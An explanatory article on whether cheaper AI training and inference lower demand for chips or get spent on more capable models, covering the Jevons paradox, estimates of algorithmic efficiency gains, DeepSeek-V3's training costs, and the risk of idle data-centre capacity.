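# Does cheaper AI reduce the demand for computing power, or do labs spend the savings on more capable models?

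## What the disagreement is about

Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. These discoveries might reduce demand for AI chips and leave some data centres underused, or developers might use the freed computing power to build better models. Since early 2025, investors, economists and the heads of AI companies have argued publicly about which will happen.

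Suppose a lab has set aside $100 million to train a model, and its researchers then find a method that halves the computing work needed for a model of that ability. The lab can train the model it had planned for $50 million and keep the rest, or it can spend the whole $100 million and get a model as good as one that would have cost $200 million without the method. The choice depends on what a better model would earn and on what else the lab could do with $50 million.

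### The terms

In AI, "compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running models. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. They also use the word for the capacity of the chips that do this work.

A training run is the computation that produces a released model. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data, and continues with post-training, which shapes its skills and reasoning. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

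Labs also use compute on experiments that never become products. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim compare this work to chemistry, where a lab tries and discards many mixtures before it finds a formula. R&D compute includes both the experiments and the final training runs. A published cost for a "final training run" leaves out the experiments, so readers who take it for the full cost can badly underestimate what a model cost to develop.

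An efficiency gain is any change in method or hardware that lowers the compute or money needed to reach a given capability. A better method reduces the number of operations needed, whereas a better chip lets a lab do the same number of operations for less money. Researchers call it an access effect when a gain lets more developers afford an existing capability, and a performance effect when it lets a developer with a given budget reach a higher capability. Only the performance effect improves frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given date.

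One line of algebra covers both of the choices open to the lab with $100 million:

eC = A × C

C is physical compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and eC is "effective compute", the product of the two. The new method doubles A. If the lab wants only the model it had planned, eC stays fixed and C falls by half. If the lab keeps its budget, C stays fixed and eC doubles. Over several years, demand for physical compute rises if the eC that developers aim for grows faster than A, and falls if it grows more slowly. For example, if A triples in a year, developers who aim for four times the eC will need a third more physical compute, and those who aim for twice the eC will need a third less.

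Stranded capacity means chips and data centres that cannot earn back their cost because demand fell short. The sums at risk are large. The investment bank Jefferies cited projections that the four largest American cloud companies would spend about $695 billion on capital investment in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027, according to Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026).

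### Cheaper AI and the rebound in use

Efficiency gains make AI cheaper to run as well as to train, and people may respond by running it more. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect.

William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist, described an extreme case of it in *The Coal Question* (1865). Better steam engines got more power from each ton of coal, which made coal worth using for many more purposes, so demand for it rose. Jevons thought it was a mistake to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) quotes him as writing, "The very contrary is the truth." When the extra use outweighs the saving, as it did with coal, the result is called the Jevons paradox.

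Whether the paradox appears depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose customers buy 100 AI tasks a day at $1 each, and each task takes one unit of compute. A new method halves the compute per task, and competition pushes the price down to 50 cents. If the elasticity stays constant at ε, customers now buy 100 × 2^ε tasks a day, which take 50 × 2^ε units of compute.

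| Elasticity | Tasks bought per day | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, people use AI a good deal more, but the data centre's workload still falls by 29 per cent. At an elasticity of one, use doubles, which exactly offsets the halving of the computing power needed for each use. The example also assumes that the price falls as far as the cost. If the seller keeps the saved 50 cents as profit, customers have no reason to buy more, and the demand for computing power halves.

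Coal use in the 1860s is weak evidence of where AI falls in that table. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, warns against relying on the analogy because most studies of modern energy markets find a rebound too weak to raise total consumption. The effect also varies by market. Barnett says more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money.

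### Who holds which view

On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* called a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Most commentators blamed the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which had matched some leading American models after a final training run that reportedly cost $5.6 million. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* suggested leaked news of American tariffs on Taiwanese chips as another possible cause.

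The fixed-target view is that users need only a certain level of capability. Most of the work that businesses want done is work that ordinary people already do. Once a model does a task reliably, a more capable model adds nothing on that task, so every further efficiency gain reduces the compute used. The clearest statement of this view is an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It predicts that human-level AI will be "good enough" for many real-world tasks, much as ordinary processors became good enough once people mostly used their computers for browsing, video and email, and that demand for chips to train large models from scratch will then fall. However, the essay also expects compute for inference to rise, so its forecast of falling demand applies only to training.

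Investors approached the question through the chip market. Two days before the sell-off, the analyst Jeffrey Emanuel posted a 12,000-word "short case for Nvidia", an argument for betting against its shares. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) called it probably the best guide to the economics of AI. Emanuel thought DeepSeek's methods might reduce the total computing power needed for training and inference far below what chip buyers had projected, though he allowed that use could grow fast enough to outweigh the savings. As Axios noted, his argument went well beyond DeepSeek, and much of it concerned rival chips and Nvidia's profit margins, which could fall even if demand for computing power did not.

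Others have doubted the forecasts of demand without claiming that improving models stops being worthwhile. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* argues that forecasters count waste as need. (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) The Kent Clark Center's writer accepted the logic of the Jevons paradox but found it questionable, at best, that demand for AI would rise as much as the paradox requires. Jefferies is the most pessimistic about investment returns. The base case in its newsletter *GREED & fear*, quoted by Open Magazine in July 2026, is "massive capital destruction" in America while customers move to cheaper Chinese open-source models. American investors could lose their money in this way even if the world used more compute than ever.

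On the returns-to-capability view, better models will keep earning enough that labs will spend their efficiency savings on capability instead of keeping them as profit. Dario Amodei, head of the AI lab Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that savings in training end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by the company's finances. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted on the day of the sell-off that as AI became more efficient and accessible "we will see its use skyrocket" (Fortune, 2025). Barnett expects better algorithms to raise spending on compute even as a share of the economy, provided AI becomes able to do new kinds of work.

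Amodei's claim is about training, whereas Nadella's is about use. Amodei could be right even if lower prices did little to increase people's use of AI. If enough people wanted more of the present models, Nadella's claim could hold even if no lab ever trained a better one. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia repeated the point about use in April 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that greater efficiency leads people to "all sorts of new ways to use a thing". Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft rents them out and Anthropic must persuade investors to pay for them, so all three men had a reason to favor the conclusion. It may still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to look for evidence beyond their own statements.

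The two sides agree more than that week's share prices suggested. Barnett grants that if deep learning, the technique behind current models, is "hitting a wall", then better algorithms should reduce spending on compute. In *DeepSeek AI Coverage Summary* (2025), Eric Compton, an equities strategist at Morningstar, reached nearly the same condition from an investor's perspective. He argued that a pessimist about chip spending has to assume that costs will fall dramatically while performance barely improves. Compton thought that unlikely and expected cheaper AI to find more uses, but admitted that nobody knew how efficiency and extra demand would balance out. The dispute is therefore mostly a factual one about whether more capability will continue to be worth paying for, and for how long.

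### From one discovery to the world's demand

An efficiency gain discovered in one lab affects the world's demand for chips through several steps, and either view can fail at any of them. Much depends first on how large the gain is, and on whether it still works at the scale of the largest models or only helps others copy existing ones. The next step depends on whether developers and their customers want more capable models. If they are content with current capability, the gain immediately saves computing power. If they want more, the lab still has to choose a budget, weighing the revenue from a better model against its cost, within the limits of the money and chips it can get. After the model's release, the elasticity of demand determines whether the lower running cost increases use enough to absorb the saving.

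The last step is to look at what labs and their customers did. This is difficult because nobody can observe how much compute they would have bought without the efficiency gain. A rise in spending after a gain refutes the claim that such gains always cut spending, but it does not prove that the gain caused the rise.

People also disagree because they mean different quantities by "compute demand". The compute used in one training run, by one lab and by the whole world can move in different directions. For example, a lab might use 100 units of compute a year: 10 for its final training run, 30 for experiments and 60 for inference. If a new method halves the compute needed for the training run to 5 units, and the lab gives the 5 it saved to its experimenters, its total is still 100. If six smaller firms that couldn't afford a 10-unit run can now afford a 5-unit one, their runs add 30 units to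 the world's total. Reports that the cost of training had halved and that a chipmaker had record orders could then both be true.

Amodei pointed to reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Its final training run cost only a few million dollars, but the comparison is loose, because the chips can be used for years and the smaller figure covers using only some of them for one job. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs. Investors who divided the industry's chip orders by the cost ratio of two training runs were treating the cost of a single run as a measure of worldwide demand for chips.

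The world's total compute can be a poor guide to whether data centres will sit idle. The Max Planck essay forecasts that providers will cut costs by moving inference to users' phones and laptops. Total compute could then keep growing while the big data centres lost work to those devices. Companies also order buildings and chips well before the demand they are meant to serve, so capacity can sit unused even in a growing market if growth is slower than the builders expected.

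## How fast a given capability gets cheaper, and which gains also improve the best models

An efficiency gain can reduce demand for compute by at most the amount it saves. Published estimates of that saving range from less than twofold to more than tenfold a year, partly because some measure prices and others measure quantities of compute. The estimates also differ in whether they describe the best models or cheap copies of older ones.

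### The price of a fixed score

Analysts can track the price of AI at constant quality with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They plot every model on sale by its score and its cost per question. The cheapest models at each score form a curve, which drops as new models come out. The fall in price is the drop at a fixed score between two dates.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Mathematics got cheaper faster (16- to 19-fold a year) than game puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

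Their main example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. The price fell about 80-fold a year, far faster than average, because prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score. They drop 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium for it, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't reduce the computing needed to answer each question.

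Earlier estimates varied even more. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. It measured the price per token (a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes), which can mislead because newer reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. It found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and October 2025.

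### From a price to a quantity of compute

The price of a task has three parts:

price = operations per task × cost per operation × markup

The number of operations a task takes depends on how large the model is and how many tokens it writes. The cost per operation depends mostly on chips, and the seller's markup mostly on competition. Suppose a task sells for 12 cents and the computing costs the seller 6 cents. Over the next year, a smaller model does the task with a third of the operations, chips become 1.5 times cheaper per operation, and competition cuts the price from twice the seller's cost to 1.2 times. The cost falls to 1.33 cents and the price to 1.6 cents. The price has fallen 7.5-fold, but the number of operations has fallen only threefold.

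The assumption about chips in that example is close to the real figure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Markups are harder to see, because companies rarely publish their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. After adjusting the price trend for the fall in hardware prices, they found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. The estimate would still be wrong if hosting companies sold at a loss. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, similarly objected there that investors have covered AI companies' losses,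 so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

If customers wanted only the tasks they already buy, as the fixed-target view holds, a threefold gain in compute efficiency would cut the compute needed for those tasks by two thirds in a year. Mistaking the 13-fold price decline for a compute saving would put the cut at 92 per cent. The returns-to-capability view also depends on the compute figure, because that figure determines how much extra effective compute a lab gets from the chips it already has.

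Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, even though the cost of achieving any given score fell a lot. Newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length, which used up the savings. Testers usually want to examine the latest models, so their spending is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would buy.

### The same training result for less compute

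The usual figure for training comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Using data on more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given pre-training performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of two- to sixfold a year.

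A newer comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), notes that the training estimate roughly matches the inference estimate once hardware improvements are excluded. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), thinks the match is a coincidence because training and running a model became cheaper for different reasons.

Ho has since raised the estimate but become less sure of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The data are thin because labs seldom disclose how much compute they used, and comparing a single pair of models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth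 of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold gain over a year. The economist Parker Whitfill also argued that one of Ho's statistical models wrongly treats all labs as equally efficient at any date, and that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower.

Two other estimates differ even more. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held the data and model size fixed and found a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models that had reached an existing level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

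| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training to equal performance, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training, including post-training | about 10× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability that already exists | about 60× |

Gundlach and MIRI could both be right. A company that is catching up can use better data and learn from models that others have already built. Gundlach's figure excludes changes in the data, which may well account for much of the difference between the two estimates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that most of the improvement came from the datasets, although they called it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The 60-fold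 figure is probably far too high for a lab planning its next frontier model, because it measures the cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached.

### One gain, two developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, introduced the access and performance effects with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

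p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. Either change shifts the curve on a graph of performance against investment, and the horizontal shift is called the access effect and the vertical shift the performance effect. The graph is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the curve's slope.

Suppose a small developer can spend $10 million on a training run and a large one can spend $1 billion. The small developer's model scores 70 on some test, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, so the large developer's model scores 90. If training then becomes ten times more efficient for both, the small developer reaches 80, which used to cost $100 million, and the large one reaches 100, which would have cost $10 billion. The gap between them is still 20 points.

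How the gain affects demand for compute depends on what customers want. If a score of 80 is enough for all of them, total spending falls. Before the gain, only the large developer could supply that score, by spending $100 million. Afterwards, both developers can supply it for $10 million each, or $20 million in total. Total spending would return to $100 million only if ten developers each trained their own model. But if customers will pay enough for a score of 100, the large developer has a reason to keep spending the full $1 billion.

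The equal gap in this example depends on assuming that each tenfold increase is worth 10 points. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance can hit a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which further progress hardly mattered and smaller developers could catch up. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expect something similar for AI in general. They argue that each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the last, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones.

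Both developers in the example also got the same gain. In practice, leading labs keep many of their methods secret, and some methods work much better for developers who already have a lot of compute.

### Methods that work better at scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided training methods into two groups. Compute-independent methods help about equally at any scale. Compute-dependent methods mainly help large models, and do little for small ones or even harm them. The researchers measured each method's "compute-equivalent gain", the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

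They trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at two sizes. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the researchers counted how many steps each modified model took to match the unmodified one. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
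| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention are less demanding versions of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others. Both hurt the smaller model badly and the larger one only slightly, as Sanderson and colleagues expected of compute-dependent methods. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, helped both models.

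The experiment is weaker evidence than that description suggests. Neither attention method beat the baseline on this measure, so the test did not show a benefit emerging at scale. The figures for the larger model are also puzzling, because both methods ended with a lower error than the baseline, which should have given them gains above 1. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The case for large compute-dependent gains rests mainly on the team's reading of earlier papers. They estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and about 1.7-fold each for layer normalization and rotary embeddings.

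In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's team had estimated for AI methods between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer to measure how much each had contributed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By Ho's reading of their results, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

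On those two figures, the advantage grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If the trend holds up to the scale of 2023 models, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain at that scale. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, multiplies that gain by another 3.7. The total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

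If that is right, the two developers in the earlier example would not receive the same gain. If a new method's advantage grew with compute as the transformer's did over the LSTM, a method that gave the large developer a tenfold gain would give a developer with a hundredth of the compute only about a 1.5-fold gain. A lab that used the method to shrink its training run would also lose some of the gain. Labs would therefore have more reason to use the gain to train a larger model, and efficiency figures measured at the frontier would overstate the savings on small models.

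*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scale as conclusively shown. Ho is rightly more cautious, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the headline results extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. The bias may also reflect what researchers looked for, since labs that expected ever larger budgets had little reason to seek methods for small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead them to find some.

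A method that helps at large scale may still take little computing power to develop. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in two recent models. About half could have been developed with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Copying a better model

Other gains mostly help developers who are behind. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while the algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of only 7.5. But the compute required for some modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Methods that work best at large scale cannot explain such a fall among small models.

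Distillation probably explains some of it. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student needs far less training of its own. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho discusses, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute.

That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 100 units, the two models together took 103, so distillation saves compute only when somebody wants a second model of similar ability. It therefore has a strong access effect and very little performance effect. Ho explains that if the largest model anyone has trained used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it can't produce the better model that would take another 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The two effects can overlap, though, because a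 lab can train a very large teacher for its own use and sell only the student. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 came partly from GPT-4.5 in this way.

Byrnes argues that distillation explains most of the efficiency gains in inference. If so, much of the 13-fold annual fall in prices depends on someone continuing to train better teacher models, which takes compute.

### DeepSeek-V3

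DeepSeek-V3, whose reported $5.6 million training cost alarmed investors in January 2025, combined several kinds of efficiency gain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates that cost from 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours and post-training only 5,000.

The usual comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse and took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, about 11 times as many. A common rule of thumb shows where the difference came from. Training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses on that token:

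- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Llama result agrees with the figure in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta and DeepSeek trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of DeepSeek's saving in operations came from using fewer parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which are used for any one token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates a similar total for DeepSeek-V3, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from standard formulas and concludes that the design follows the known scaling laws.

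The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advance. Mixture-of-experts models had existed for years, and Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which one trained about seven times faster than a conventional model. Meta had chosen a conventional design. Much of the 11-fold gap therefore reflects that choice, and a lab that already used mixtures of experts could expect to save much less by copying DeepSeek.

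The effect on demand for compute depends mostly on whether the techniques also work in larger training runs. Mixture of experts very probably does. Sanderson and colleagues found that it helped most in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, because small models have less capacity to divide among specialists. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author's account of the same research, describes DeepSeek's most important innovations as working best at scale.

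DeepSeek's engineering should carry over as well, with some conditions. The company did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and let the chips work faster, and it was the first to show that this worked on an extremely large model. A scheduling method called DualPipe reduces idle time by letting chips exchange data while they calculate. According to DeepSeek, it will keep idle time close to zero in larger models as long as calculation and communication grow in proportion. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model stores about text it has already processed. This mainly makes inference cheaper, and the savings should grow as texts get longer. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which raised its benchmark scores and can speed up its answers, though how the benefit changes with scale is less clear.

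A lab with Meta's budget could therefore use most of these methods to train a much better model, instead of training a similar one with a tenth of the compute. Distillation is the exception. DeepSeek gave V3 part of its reasoning ability by training it on outputs from R1, a separate reasoning model, which helps explain why post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours. That total excludes the compute that went into R1, and a lab that wanted a model that reasons better than R1 would have needed a stronger teacher or a way to train the ability directly.

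## How a fixed capability target would leave data centres idle

On the fixed-target view, labs would stop training new frontier models once a model could reliably do every job people wanted done, and would then use their chips only for inference.

### The share of capacity in use

Let N be the number of tasks people want done in a year and c the compute one task takes at the start. Let e be the efficiency of the methods compared with the start, so that e is 1 at first and 10 after a tenfold gain. If T is the compute that labs use for research and training, then

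compute needed = T + Nc/e

While the target is out of reach, T can be large. Once the target model exists, a better one would earn nothing, and T falls to zero, or close to it if labs still run a few experiments to make the model cheaper. If the installed chips can do K units of computing in a year,

share of capacity in use = Nc/(eK)

The lab in the earlier example uses 100 units of compute a year, 60 of them for inference. If it has no spare chips, reaching the target ends training, which frees the other 40 units and leaves 60 per cent of the chips busy. If efficiency then doubles and the number of tasks stays the same, 30 per cent are busy. Training can end only once, but every later efficiency gain would leave more chips idle.

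To keep the same share of chips busy, the number of tasks has to grow as fast as efficiency multiplied by capacity. Suppose the compute per task falls tenfold in a year while capacity grows 2.6-fold. Tasks must then grow 26-fold. If they grew only tenfold, an operator that began the year with 80 per cent of its chips busy would end it with 31 per cent busy.

The tenfold fall is an assumption, and it is much larger than the roughly threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for inference. In the table, capacity growth stays at 2.6-fold and 80 per cent of the chips are busy at the start.

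| Fall in compute per task | Growth in tasks that keeps chips equally busy | Share in use if tasks grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.2-fold | 154% |
| 3-fold | 7.8-fold | 103% |
| 5-fold | 13-fold | 62% |
| 10-fold | 26-fold | 31% |

A share above 100 per cent means customers want more work than the chips can do. With a threefold efficiency gain, the operator runs slightly short of chips, but with a tenfold gain, more than two thirds of them sit idle. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an efficiency figure that nobody knows well.

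Recent data suggest roughly tenfold growth in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers both grew about tenfold a year. But a token count is a poor stand-in for N. Newer models write more tokens per task, so token counts overstate growth in the number of tasks, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens came from small, cheap models.

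### How fast capacity is growing

The 2.6-fold figure for capacity is one of three recent estimates from Epoch AI's researchers.

| What the estimate counts | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Total computing power | 2.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |
| Total capacity for agentic inference | 4.6-fold | year to mid-2026 |

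The quarterly sales figure comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026), and the two totals come from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). Agentic inference means running a model to carry out a long task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program.

Chip sales and the total stock of computing power can grow at different rates for several years. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second, and 2.5 times as much each year after that. The total grows sevenfold in the second year, then 3.1-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold, and its annual growth gradually approaches 2.5-fold. Something like this happened after ChatGPT came out. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025. Sales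 growth may be slowing further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

Li's two totals differ because they measure different abilities of the same chips. The 2.6-fold figure counts arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. The 4.6-fold figure uses an index, explained in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. To write each new token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far from memory. In long tasks, this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI also estimated in May 2026 that the memory bandwidth of the world's stock of AI chips, the speed at which they fetch data, was growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their arithmetic capacity, which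 was growing 3.4-fold.

For long agentic tasks, then, 4.6 is the better figure for growth in K. With a threefold efficiency gain, the number of these tasks would have to grow about 14-fold in a year to keep the chips equally busy, compared with about eightfold on the arithmetic measure. Better hardware therefore strengthens the fixed-target argument more for these tasks than a count of operations suggests.

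Some of the chips in these totals are not yet running. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Between a fifth and two fifths of the capacity sold could therefore have been idle at that date, even with customers waiting for it.

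### Four assumptions about stranded chips

The fixed-target argument assumes that the capability target does not change, that people want a limited number of tasks done, that there is no other work for older chips, and that efficiency gains arrive before the chips wear out or earn back their cost.

The target has already moved at least once. In 2023 people typically used language models for short conversations. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agentic jobs have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models to customers. These jobs need far more computing power. Epoch AI modelled how fast all the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but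 only 500 million if each contained 128,000, which is realistic for a long coding session. The longer requests therefore need about 40 times as much capacity per token generated, enough to offset a 40-fold efficiency gain.

Chips fall idle if tasks grow more slowly than efficiency and capacity combined, even if there is no limit on the number of tasks. A limit can also have no effect for years and then take effect suddenly. Suppose people will eventually want a thousand times as many tasks as today, and use grows tenfold a year. Use reaches the limit after three years, and until then demand looks unlimited. If efficiency then triples in the fourth year and capacity grows 2.6-fold because owners ordered chips in advance, the share of chips in use drops from 80 per cent to 10 per cent that year. If the owners had foreseen the limit and added no chips, the share would still have dropped to 27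 per cent.

Older chips do have other uses at present. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other users probably include smaller developers, companies that host open-weight models, and social media companies, which use AI to choose posts and advertisements. Third-party estimates suggest that such recommendation systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Labs also use one another's chips. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its rival Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

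That deal took place during a shortage, when hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year. In a glut, many owners would be looking for renters at once, and old chips would compete with much better new ones. NVIDIA advertises that its GB300 system produces tokens for as little as a tenth of what they cost on the older H200, with up to 15 times the output for the same electrical power. Those are a seller's best-case figures, but even if the true advantage is half as large, an operator short of electricity would have good reason to unplug a working H200. Owners could probably find some use for old chips, but it might not earn enough to justify running them.

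The assumption about timing is easy to meet if the other three hold. Suppose chips last five years and owners buy no more. If the chips' ages are evenly spread, capacity shrinks by about a fifth in the first year. A 1.25-fold efficiency gain would cut the computing needed by the same fraction, and a threefold gain would leave chips idle much faster than they wore out.

A data centre that ends up idle may still have made a profit, though. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $10,000 a year after running costs. If demand disappears after four years, the chip has already earned $40,000, so its owner has made money. A chip can also lose money while it is busy. If the same chip's income halves after the first year and the owner replaces it after the fourth, it earns only $25,000, which is less than it cost, so it counts as stranded.

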